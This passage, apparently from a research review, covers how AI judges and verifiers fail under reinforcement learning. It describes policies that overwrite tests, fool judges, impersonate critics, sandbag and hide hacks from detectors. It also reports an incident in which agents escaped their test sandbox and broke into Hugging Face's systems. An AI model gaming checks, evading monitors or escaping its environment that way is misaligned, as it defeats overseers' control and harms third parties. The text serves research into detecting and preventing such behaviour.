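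The simplest form of this drift is towards trivial tests. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, call it permissiveness collapse. If a test earns reward when programs pass it, the best test is one that every program passes. Their system, CoVer, trains one model both to write programs and to write tests, and it uses trusted tests from the dataset to keep the generated ones useful. For each problem the model writes 16 programs, and y is the share of the trusted tests that each program passes. A generated test then earns

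reward = I(E; y) if E and y rise together, otherwise 0

where E records which programs pass the generated test, and I(E; y) is the mutual information, or how much knowing E tells you about y. Suppose that programs A and B pass all the trusted tests while C and D pass a quarter of them.

| Programs that pass the generated test | Mutual information | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 0 bits | 0 |
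| A and C | 0 bits | 0 |
| C and D | 1 bit | 0 |
| A and B | 1 bit | 1 |

The third test separates good programs from bad ones perfectly but accepts the wrong ones, which is why the formula also checks the direction.

With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model solved an average of 35.9% of problems at the first attempt across five benchmarks. When the researchers instead rewarded any test that all the correct programs passed, the model solved 33.9%, hardly better than the 33.5% it solved after training without test-writing. Two independent runs of the full method differed by 0.6 points, so the two-point gap between the rewards is probably real, but the 0.4-point gain over training without test-writing may be noise.

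Tests can also become repetitive. When many generated tests catch the same programs, training rewards all of them and makes that kind of test even more common. CoVer therefore generates 32 tests and keeps 16, favouring those that differ in their inputs and in which programs pass them. Without this step, the average fell to 34.3%.

Trusted tests do not prevent every kind of joint drift. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to solve programming problems and to score pairs of its own solutions, using trusted tests to determine which solutions were correct. They describe two ways this training can collapse. The model can score every solution 0.5, which avoids large errors but doesn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, so they rewarded only scores within 0.2 of the right answer. The model can also start writing empty solutions because these are easy to judge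 correctly, so they trained the judging role only on pairs that contained at least one correct solution.

Using separate models to produce and judge outputs removes the incentive to make judging easy. *Code-A1* (2026) uses two models with opposing goals, one to write code and one to test it, because a single model that does both and can read the code it is testing may write trivial tests and still gain overall when its code passes.

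### When the judge becomes too hostile

A judge rewarded for making programs fail may learn to fail correct ones. The easiest way is to write a test with the wrong expected answer. A subtler way is to test something the task never specified, such as the average of an empty list. Correct programs then get no more reward than careless ones, and the policy either stops learning or learns mainly to guard against far-fetched tests. On the training curves, the judge appears to have beaten the policy, even though it has become less accurate.

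*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) deals with this by training its test-writing judge in two stages. A useful test must be sound, meaning that a trusted reference solution passes it, and must also catch plausible wrong programs. Rewarding the judge only for catching programs encourages unsound tests, but requiring both qualities from the start gives reward too rarely for the judge to learn. The first stage therefore rewards soundness, and the second rewards catching incorrect programs. Another option is to let the policy appeal against a test.

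ARA's experiments suggest that a more adversarial Hacker can make the policy worse at solving problems, even when there are good examples to learn from. When Beigi and colleagues doubled the Hacker's incentive to evade the Auditor, code gaming by the real policy fell slightly, from 18.4% to 17.5%. But the policy solved only 35.8% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 38.4% under the default setting and 37.1% under plain reinforcement learning. An Auditor trained against more evasive cheating probably also rejected honest work more often.

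### What remains unsolved

Damani and colleagues acknowledge that some instability remains. They and the other two groups found settings that worked on models with at most about 8 billion parameters, but the experiments don't show how to adjust those settings for a larger model or a longer run.

The lack of true examples is the harder problem. CoVer, V1 and the two-stage method all use trusted tests to reward the programs, so a drifting judge cannot directly distort the policy's reward. Relying on these tests also confines the methods to tasks that already have them, where developers least need a learned judge. Nunez and Najafirad leave a version without trusted tests to future work. They expect it would have to overcome both trivial tests and "coordinated hallucinations", in which the programs and the tests share a mistake.

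## Acting on a judge's verdict during training

When a judge flags an output during reinforcement learning, the developer can subtract reward (a gated reward is a graded form of this penalty), drop the output from training, or record the flag and leave training unchanged. This choice determines how much harm the judge's mistakes do and how strongly training pushes the policy to exploit them.

### What happens to a flagged hack

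Wong and colleagues compared penalties with dropping in their programming task, where the policy can overwrite the function that tests its code. Code that passes earns 3.5, and code that compiles but fails earns 0.5. The policy writes 16 attempts at each problem. The training algorithm, GRPO, makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below, in proportion to the difference. (It also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which the example below ignores.)

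The table covers a smaller group with one honest solution, one hack that the judge flags and two failures. It shows how far each reward is from the group's average. The penalty is 3, the same as the reward for passing.

| Response to the flag | Honest solution | Hack | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record it | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Subtract 3 | +2.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Drop the output | +2.0 | No update | −1.0 |

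If the developer only records the judge's flag, training reinforces the hack as strongly as an honest solution. Penalising the hack discourages it as much as a failed attempt. Dropping the hack removes it from the comparison with other attempts, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

Neither response helps with a hack that the judge misses. If the policy cannot solve a problem, a missed hack grouped with three failures is the only attempt with a high reward, so it gets a push of +2.25. A flagged hack in the same group would get no push, because the penalty lowers its reward to 0.5, the same as the failures.

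Recording the judge's verdict without using it in training puts the least pressure on the judge, because training then does not favour outputs that evade it. Some pressure returns if the developer uses the records to decide which runs to keep. The drawback is that hacking spreads until somebody acts on the records, for example by repairing the tests or returning to an earlier version of the policy. With no intervention, the policy learned to hack in all ten of Wong and colleagues' runs on the standard problems.

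### When most flags are wrong

Cheating is often rare when training begins, and most of a judge's flags are then mistakes. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 outputs contain cheating, and that the judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest outputs. It would flag 180 outputs correctly and 490 wrongly, so about 73% of its flags would be mistakes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
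| Cheating | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The judge is wrong in 490 of its 670 flags, or about 73%. In testing, the Qwen judge in the programming task caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of other outputs, so about 72% of its flags would be wrong at the same base rate. The proportion falls as cheating becomes more common, and would be only about 5% in the example if half of all outputs involved cheating.

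A penalty still pushes the policy away from cheating when cheating is rare, because cheating loses reward 90% of the time and honest work only 5% of the time. However, 73% of all the penalties fall on honest work. These wrong flags mostly add noise if they are random, but if they fall on one unusual, legitimate way of writing code, the policy learns to avoid it. Early in training, this effect may be stronger than the effect on cheating.

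Dropping the flagged outputs removes 6.7% of the training data and cuts the share of cheating outputs from 2% to about 0.2%. The policy learns nothing from honest outputs that the judge wrongly flags, but it is not penalized for them. The 20 cheating outputs that remain still receive their full reward.

For a developer who records flags, the base rate is mainly a problem of labour. Somebody has to read 670 outputs to find 180 that cheat, or nearly four for each real case. Counting flags is cheaper. If f is the share of all outputs that the judge flags, d the share of cheating it catches and a the share of honest work it wrongly flags, then

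share of outputs that cheat = (f − a) / (d − a)

If a judge catches 90% of cheating outputs, wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and flags 6.7% of outputs overall, the estimated cheating rate is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. Wong and colleagues trained on 256 outputs per step, which is too few to distinguish 2% cheating from none in a single step. Over 20 steps, the judge would be expected to raise 343 flags with 2% cheating and 256 with none, which differ by more than five standard deviations. Keeping the detection and false-alarm rates up to date requires fresh labels, for instance from random audits.

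### How large should a penalty be?

The same two rates determine whether a penalty makes honesty worthwhile. Let P be the penalty and s the share of honest attempts that succeed. With the rewards in the programming task, a hack earns 3.5 − dP on average, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − aP. Honest work earns more when

(d − a) × P > 3 × (1 − s)

With P = 3, honest work earns more than hacking under the example judge once the policy solves more than 15% of the problems. Under the Qwen judge, with d = 0.67 and a = 0.035, the threshold is about 36%. The policy initially solved about 20% of its training problems, so early in training a hack that reliably passed the tests would have earned more than honest work, even before the judge lost any accuracy.

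A weaker penalty helps much less. With P = 1.5, even a perfect judge would need a policy that solves more than half the problems. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, penalties half the size of the reward for passing did not stop the hacking. Doubling the penalty lowers the success rate needed, but also doubles the reward lost to every wrong flag. When Wong and colleagues used a double-weight penalty that rose with a detector's suspicion, 40% of runs collapsed. In most collapsed runs across the study, the policy's success rate fell below half its starting level.

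The formula also explains why easier problems helped. Wong and colleagues raised the starting success rate from 20% to 49% by changing the mix of problems, without using a judge. Hacking took hold in 60% of runs instead of all of them, and began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of these runs made almost no difference, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking.

A penalty is simplest to apply when the check is exact. In the number puzzle, where comparing files catches every hack, Khalifa and colleagues subtracted 25%, 50% or 75% of the reward when they detected one. All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, larger penalties worked better, and the gold reward kept improving. Two versions of an instruction not to modify the tests also suppressed hacking, but the stricter version brought the gold reward down to zero and the milder one left it near 0.4.

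### Two benchmarks of penalties and dropping

Wong, Engels and Nanda published a first benchmark in December 2025, with three runs of 200 steps for each setting. When they used the true labels to flag hacks, penalising the flagged outputs kept hacking near zero, and dropping them let it rise only to 0.9%. Both resulting models were better at programming than one trained without the loophole.

With imperfect judges, there was a trade-off between dropping outputs and penalising them. Across judges of different quality, hacking rose above 20% in four of the runs that dropped outputs but in only one that used penalties. At equal judge accuracy, however, policies trained by dropping outputs could solve 2.3 percentage points more problems. The penalty run that exceeded 20% used a 90% accurate judge and a penalty of 3. Hacks in that run received an average reward of 0.8 after penalties, compared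 with 0.5 for failed attempts, so training still favoured hacking on problems the policy could not solve. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for hacks to −0.1.

Dropping flagged outputs can also fail by removing too much. In one run, the judge eventually flagged more than half of the outputs, and the few hacks it missed then dominated what was left.

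Dropping flagged outputs looked less safe in the November 2026 study, which used ten runs of up to 400 steps for each setting. Even when Wong and colleagues used true labels to drop every hack, the policy learned to hack in four of the ten runs. This happened because an output counted as a hack only if it both overwrote the tests and failed to solve the problem. Outputs that overwrote the tests but solved the problem stayed in training and earned full reward, so the policy learned to overwrite the tests routinely. This is another reason to flag attempts as well as successful hacks.

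Stronger penalties suppressed hacking more reliably but put more optimisation pressure on the judge, which can teach a model to conceal what the judge penalises. This may not show up in the hacking rate. In one run, a penalty based on an oversensitive detector prevented hacking completely, but the detector's catch rate on a saved set of hacks fell from 89% to 48%. If the model had discovered the hack later, the detector would have missed about half the cases.

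Wong and colleagues then tried to improve the judges in two other tasks. In one, a policy answered medical questions and could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, it wrote short biographies and could earn extra reward by inventing facts, because the reward gave too much weight to detail. They lowered the threshold for flagging, used easier problems, and either used a stronger judge or, for detectors that read the policy's activations, dropped outputs instead of penalising them.

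In the medical task, the improved judge lowered the hacking rate by 23 points, to about the level of a policy trained without the loophole, with no loss of performance. The improved detector did nearly as well, with a performance loss of 1.2 points. In testing, it had caught 75% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 48% of other answers, so false flags can do surprisingly little harm when they only remove data.

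On the harder biography task, the improved judge lowered hacking by 86 points, but the reference text supported only 32% of the policy's factual claims, compared with 11% without a judge and 49% for a policy trained on a properly weighted reward. The improved detector lowered hacking by only 9 points. Wong and colleagues conclude that no intervention fully removed hacking without reducing performance, and they recommend fixing the task itself where possible. All their results come from one model with 4 billion parameters, on tasks where they already knew the loophole.

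### Why test accuracy is a poor guide

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test goes out of date because training changes the model's outputs. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this change as a shift in distribution. Suppose one kind of hack makes up 0.1% of a test and the judge accepts it every time. This error lowers the judge's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. If training raises that hack to half of all outputs, the judge is wrong at least half the time.

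The pattern of a judge's mistakes matters as well as their number. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues simulated judges by taking the true labels and flipping a fixed share at random. A simulated judge with 70% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved performance at least as well as the real Qwen judge, which had scored 86% before training. Random mistakes have no pattern for the model in training to learn, whereas a real judge makes the same mistake whenever the same kind of output appears.

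Two of the real judges, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, had test accuracies of 85.7% and 85.2%, and each caught 67% of the hacks. The policy trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems and hacked less than the policy trained against Qwen3 235B, which solved 12.7%. GLM 5.1 is the more capable model, and the more capable judges lost less accuracy during training. The comparison included only four judges, so this pattern needs further testing before it can be treated as a rule.

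Reward models have the same problem. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public test, was negatively correlated with how much the policies trained with them improved. Accuracy on examples from the policy's own training prompts predicted improvement better.

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger contrast. It trains one model both to answer questions and to write a rubric, a list of marking criteria, for each question. A small fixed judge marks the answers against the rubric. Training switches every 50 steps between improving the answers and improving the rubrics. Rubrics earn reward for helping the judge prefer the model's recent answers to its older ones. The paper compares this method with other sources of reward, including Skywork-RM-V2, a leading reward model. The last column gives the answering model's average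 score on 12 benchmarks.

| Source of reward | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-RM-V2 | 86.4% | 80.8% | 59.7% |
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 36.6% | 41.3% | 66.7% |
| Rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| EVOLM's trained rubrics | 46.0% | 44.4% | 69.3% |

The reward model with by far the best test scores produced the weakest policy. The researchers say this is consistent with overoptimisation, but the comparison does not prove it, because a reward model and a rubric differ in more than their test scores. The gap also varied by task. The policies trained on Skywork-RM-V2 and on EVOLM's rubrics scored within a fraction of a point of each other on mathematics, but 38 points apart on one programming benchmark.

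One comparison in EVOLM avoids some of these differences by changing only the size of the judge. A judge with 4 billion parameters scored 61.6% on RewardBench 2 and produced a policy that averaged 66.5%. One with 0.6 billion scored 22.1% and produced a policy that averaged 67.9%. The difference between the policies is small, but the larger judge's lead of nearly 40 points on RewardBench 2 brought no visible benefit.

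### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

If accuracy does not show how a judge will fail, a more specific measurement might. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose multiplying how often the starting policy produces a faulty pattern by how often the judge accepts it. With N outputs per training step,

exposure = N × (share of outputs with the pattern) × (share of those that the judge accepts)

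This is the number of times per step that the policy would earn reward for the pattern at the start of training. Suppose N is 256. A pattern that appears in 4% of outputs and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6.1. One that appears in only 0.3% of outputs but fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of about 0.7. The formula predicts that the policy will exploit the more common pattern first, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

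The researchers tested this on mathematics problems, using seven judges and 14 patterns that had fooled judges in earlier work, such as an answer that is only an opening brace. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters rarely writes these patterns, so they inserted them into its fine-tuning examples at different rates. They recorded every exposure before training began.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one that fooled the judge most often in only six runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only two. The policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs.

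The measurement also explains how a more accurate judge can be less safe. The study included a judge and a version of it that had been trained further to check mathematics. The further-trained version was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the original, but it accepted a lone brace as a correct answer to 63% of the problems, while the original did so for 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original in one.

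Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The judges that proved vulnerable initially accepted about a fifth of all answers to these problems, so an accepted exploit scored far above its group's average. They accepted about two-thirds of answers to easy problems, so each accepted exploit there pushed the policy only about 40% as hard.

Removing a known loophole may delay exploitation only slightly. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the pattern that the policy had exploited first in two of the runs, the policy exploited another pattern only 10 to 20 steps later than it had exploited the original. Exposure correctly predicted the replacement in one of those two runs. It is also a poor guide to what follows the first exploit. In several runs, the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

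The main runs were artificial in that exploit patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The predictions held in all six further runs, which used two patterns at a combined 3% to 3.8%, but unaltered policies exploited nothing within 300 steps. The method cannot assign an exposure to an unlisted loophole, so it helps a developer rank known weaknesses but does not show that a judge is safe.

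### An acceptance test for a judge

The remaining option is to train a policy against the judge and see what happens before relying on the judge in an important training run.

1. Set aside a gold reward that neither the policy's training nor the judge's can use. It can be an exact check or expert labels on a sample of outputs. With 400 labelled outputs, an estimated success rate is accurate to within about five percentage points.

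2. Hold back whole families of exploit from the judge's training and tuning. If the developer splits individual examples at random, close relatives of every test case will be in the training data, and the judge will look better at recognising new hacks than it is. Holding back every example of hard-coded answers, for instance, tests whether a judge trained on edited tests can recognise something different.

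3. Measure the exposure of each known exploit, including those in the held-back families, and write down which one should appear first. Lyu and colleagues' measurements took 4,000 outputs, about 5% of what one training run produces. If the starting policy almost never produces the exploits, fine-tune a test copy on a small share of them. Otherwise, a clean result may only mean that the policy never tried one.

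4. Train against the judge at full strength, with the same penalty, problems and number of steps as the planned run, and repeat the run several times. If hacking takes hold in 40% of runs, as it did when Wong and colleagues dropped outputs using true labels, three runs would all look clean about 22% of the time. Ten would do so less than 1% of the time.

5. Score outputs from regular checkpoints with both rewards, and track how much more the proxy has risen than the gold. Also retest the judge on saved hacks.

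Suppose that a run produces these averages:

| Step | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| 300 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The proxy reward is highest at step 300, when the policy has already lost much of what it learned. The judge therefore fails the test for a 300-step run, but it might still work for a shorter one if the proxy reward also stays close to the gold reward until step 200 in the other runs.

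The gold reward needs protection too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems that used one model to rewrite another's instructions and kept whichever version scored best. In one case, agents found stored answers and passed every test, although their true success rate was 68%. In another, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The software could not read the judge's replies, so it recorded a default score of 3 for each. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was close to the average human score.

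Wahi's remedies include test cases that nobody sees during optimisation and "canary" tasks that no honest agent can pass. A perfect score on a set that includes canaries is evidence of cheating. The unseen cases become less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who redesigns the judge after every disappointing result gradually fits it to the gold reward. The final version therefore needs testing on cases, and on at least one family of exploit, that played no part in earlier rounds.

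## Rewarding judges for accurate verdicts

An acceptance test measures how well a judge performs at one moment. If the judge keeps learning, its later accuracy depends on which verdicts are rewarded and who decides whether a verdict was right.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 0.7 probability that an output is a hack, and can either flag the output or pass it. The table shows the judge's average reward under three rules. The second judge in the middle row is lenient and flags only 30% of outputs like this one.

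| What earns a reward of 1 | Flag | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 1 | 0 |
| The same verdict as a second judge | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A verdict that a check confirms | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The first rule rewards the judge most for flagging everything, including plainly honest work. The second rewards it most for staying silent about an output that is probably a hack, and if both judges learn under this rule, they can settle on passing everything and collect the full reward every time. The third rule favours the more likely verdict, but it requires someone who can check the verdict. It also treats a judge that is 51% sure the same as one that is 99% sure, although a developer would want to know the difference before deciding what to inspect.

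### The Brier score

A scoring rule grades a stated probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) defines a rule as proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability matches the true one. The Brier score is a common example:

penalty = (q − a)²

Here q is the reported probability of a hack, and a is 1 if a check finds a hack and 0 if it does not. If the judge's own estimate is p, its expected penalty is

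p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. A judge with an estimate of 0.7 therefore does best by reporting 0.7:

| Report | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Without the squaring, the penalty would be the distance between q and a. Its expected value would be 0.7 − 0.4q, so the judge would do best by exaggerating its estimate to 1.

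The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. This can cause trouble when a model reports confidence in its own answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method that gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. A model that reports its true chance p of being right then averages p − p(1 − p), or p², which is never negative. With the logarithmic penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being right would average about −0.19. It could raise that to zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

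Training on proper scores improves language models' probabilities. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) took models trained on several such scores and tested them on 965 new forecasting questions. All of them had lower Brier scores than the original model and were better calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. Real events settled these questions, so the training did not depend on another model's opinion.

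The Brier score gives a judge little incentive to search carefully for rare hacks. If 2% of outputs are hacks, a judge that always reports a hack probability of 0 has an average penalty of only 0.02, while a perfect judge has a penalty of 0. Training on a mixture in which half the outputs are hacks raises the penalty for an uninformative judge to at least 0.25. The developer then has to adjust the judge's reports for the actual rate of hacks, because evidence that justifies a report of 0.7 in that mixture justifies only about 0.045 when 2% of outputs are hacks.

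### Tasks without a safe exit

An accurate report is useful only if somebody receives it and it can change what happens next. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck escaped their isolated test environment, communicated without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems in search of solutions. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93% were among those 198.

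OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent with disallowed internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise what the agents were doing. The company had monitors that read models' reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents on 20 July.

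The agents' reasoning contained some of the missing information. One agent noted that attacking a third party was "potentially outside intended scope", and some others refused to take part. But OpenAI says one of the causes was that agents had no safe way to exit very hard tasks.

After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring of reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also making wider use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

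### Appeals, confessions and audits

In August 2026 Millidge responded to the incident with a design that resembles a court system. He presents it as speculation, and nobody has tested the whole design. It works in this order:

1. While working, the policy may appeal against an impossible task or a faulty verifier. It has to supply evidence that is easy to check, such as a directory listing without the file that the task requires, and state the probability that the appeal will succeed. Unclear appeals go to more expensive judges and finally to a person.
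2. When the task ends, a judge reports whether the policy cheated and gives its evidence. It also states how likely a stronger judge is to uphold the verdict and how likely the policy's confession is to match it.
3. Separately, the policy confesses any cheating in detail. It states how likely the confession is to hold up and how likely the judge is to have found the same hack.
4. A stronger judge compares the report with the confession and settles any difference. The Brier score, or another proper score, then determines the rewards for the stated probabilities.
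5. A small random share of the cases in which everyone reports honest work goes to an expensive audit.

The report and the confession can combine in four ways.

| Judge's report | Confession | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No hack | No hack | The policy earns its reward, unless a random audit finds a hack |
| Hack | No hack | If the stronger judge upholds the report, the judge gains, the confession loses and the hack joins an archive |
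| No hack | Hack | If the stronger judge upholds the confession, the confession gains, the judge loses and the hack joins the archive |
| Hack | Hack | If both describe the same real hack, the judge and the confession gain and the policy loses |

The third row is the most informative because it shows where the judge is weak, especially when the policy predicted that the judge would miss the hack. Later judges can use the archive to look for the same hack.

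Scoring only the appeals a policy chooses to make would teach it never to appeal. So Millidge would force appeals at random moments and penalise the policy if it predicts that an appeal it had not chosen to make would probably succeed. He would also include tasks that the developer knows are impossible. The policy might learn to recognise these tasks, so the forced appeals have to cover ordinary tasks too.

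Random audits are a weak deterrent. Suppose an honest success and a hack that fools everyone each earn 1, honest attempts succeed half the time, and flawless audits cover 1% of cases. Honest work would then earn more on average only if the penalty for a hack found in an audit exceeded 50. Audits are better at measuring what the other checks miss. If 2% of the cases in which everyone reports honest work contain a hack, auditing 150 of those cases at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one hack.

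### Do appeals and confessions work?

The evidence for appeals comes mostly from impossible programming tasks. Zhong and colleagues found that letting models stop and report a faulty task cut cheating by OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, with a similar drop for GPT-5 but a far smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Instructions alone also helped. On short problems with contradictory tests, both OpenAI models cheated more than 85% of the time when told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. When told instead to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. The researchers did not train the models to appeal, so the results don't show how many false appeals training would produce.

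*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) trains a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow each answer with a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed and reports whether it followed them. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of misbehaviour that went unreported was higher, and would be 22% if the model misbehaved in a fifth of cases.

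A policy could also try to fool the judge that grades its confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty will usually be easier. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the judge that grades its solution, so cheating has the higher expected reward. A false confession might also succeed half the time, but an honest one can point to the exact line where the policy cheated. If the confession's judge accepts such evidence 90% of the time, an honest confession has a higher expected reward than a false one.

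One experiment supports this argument. OpenAI trained a policy to write sentences with set numbers of words, and a weak judge scored both the answers and the confessions. The policy learned to write false word counts after its sentences, and the judge caught fewer of the failures. Over the same period, the policy confessed to more of its failures, until it admitted nearly all of them.

When the policy did not confess in OpenAI's tests, it was usually because it did not recognise that it had failed. Confessions are therefore least useful for subtle faults that the policy also misses. Training also appeared to make confessions worse on a test of sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). The policy admitted to wrong answers but often did not say that it had given them to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer every question in a confession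 honestly and still leave out something the questions did not cover.

Millidge's design puts confessions under a pressure that OpenAI's experiments avoided. He would keep the reward for the confession separate from the rest of the policy's training, since the policy might otherwise cheat in order to have something to confess. But he does not specify what happens to the policy's own reward when it confesses to a hack that the judge missed. Letting the policy keep that reward continues to reinforce the hack, while taking it away favours hacks that the policy does not recognise as hacks and so cannot confess.

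Another limitation is that the judge's report and the confession arrive after the task ends, which would have been too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. Only one of the design's five steps, an appeal, could have stopped the agents beforehand.

### Judges that train on known answers

Earlier work shows how a judge can improve when the developer knows the right answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model to play two roles on school mathematics problems. The model earned reward for convincing a small judge, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. Each round, they trained a fresh judge on solutions from all the earlier rounds, using the known answers to teach it to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

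Judges smaller than the policy became harder to fool. When the judge had a thousandth of the policy's training compute, attackers could still exploit it until the fourth round of retraining. When it had a hundredth, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. A judge as large as the policy did not become more robust, possibly because the two were so similar that the policy could predict the judge's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor training settings as the cause, but the result is still a reason for caution about Millidge's earlier plan, in which the detector starts from the policy's own weights.

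This training also kept solutions readable. People given 45 seconds could not reliably check solutions from a policy trained only for correct answers. When the policy was trained with the small judge, people checked its solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. However, this training achieved only about half the performance improvement of training for correctness alone, according to OpenAI's *Prover-verifier games improve legibility*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid that loss by training one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check.

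### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theoretical work has focused on which answers a judge can certify and neglected whether training will teach a model to give the right ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hard mathematics problems by training one Gemini model both to solve problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker Gemini model, whose weights stayed fixed, voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

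| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic helped more after accuracy peaked. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but declined with the judge alone, as the policy learned to hack. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions from the policy trained with the judge alone contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

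The critic's behaviour resembled the first row of the payoff table. It was told to confirm correct solutions, but it earned reward only from votes against the solver. Early in training it often conceded, but later it rarely did and instead raised trivial objections to the wording of problems. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers restricted it to 50 to 150 words.

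They also used the known answers to train the critic in two other ways. It learned to classify solutions accurately when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the weak judge to the correct verdict. This difficulty in learning to convince the judge is a problem for any design in which one judge's report has to persuade the next.

Other experiments suggest that debate helps only some judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with letting the judge hear only the solver's defence. None of the models were trained for the experiment. In three of five pairings of a strong solver and a weak judge, adding a critic cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, it made no measurable difference. Debate helped only when the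 critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

People may gain more from debate than weaker models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate raised people's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Using more AI judges did not significantly improve group accuracy. When copies of one model discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Discussion among similar judges is therefore a risky way to settle a disagreement.

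### When the last judge is wrong

Millidge's design relies on a stronger judge that can also make mistakes. The Brier score rewards the first judge for predicting the stronger judge's verdict, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose that the stronger judge confirms a share d of real hacks and wrongly declares a share a of honest outputs to be hacks. A first judge that puts the probability of a hack at p does best by reporting

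q = dp + a(1 − p)

With d = 0.8 and a = 0.1, an estimate of 0.7 becomes a report of 0.59. A developer who knows d and a can recover the original estimate from the report.

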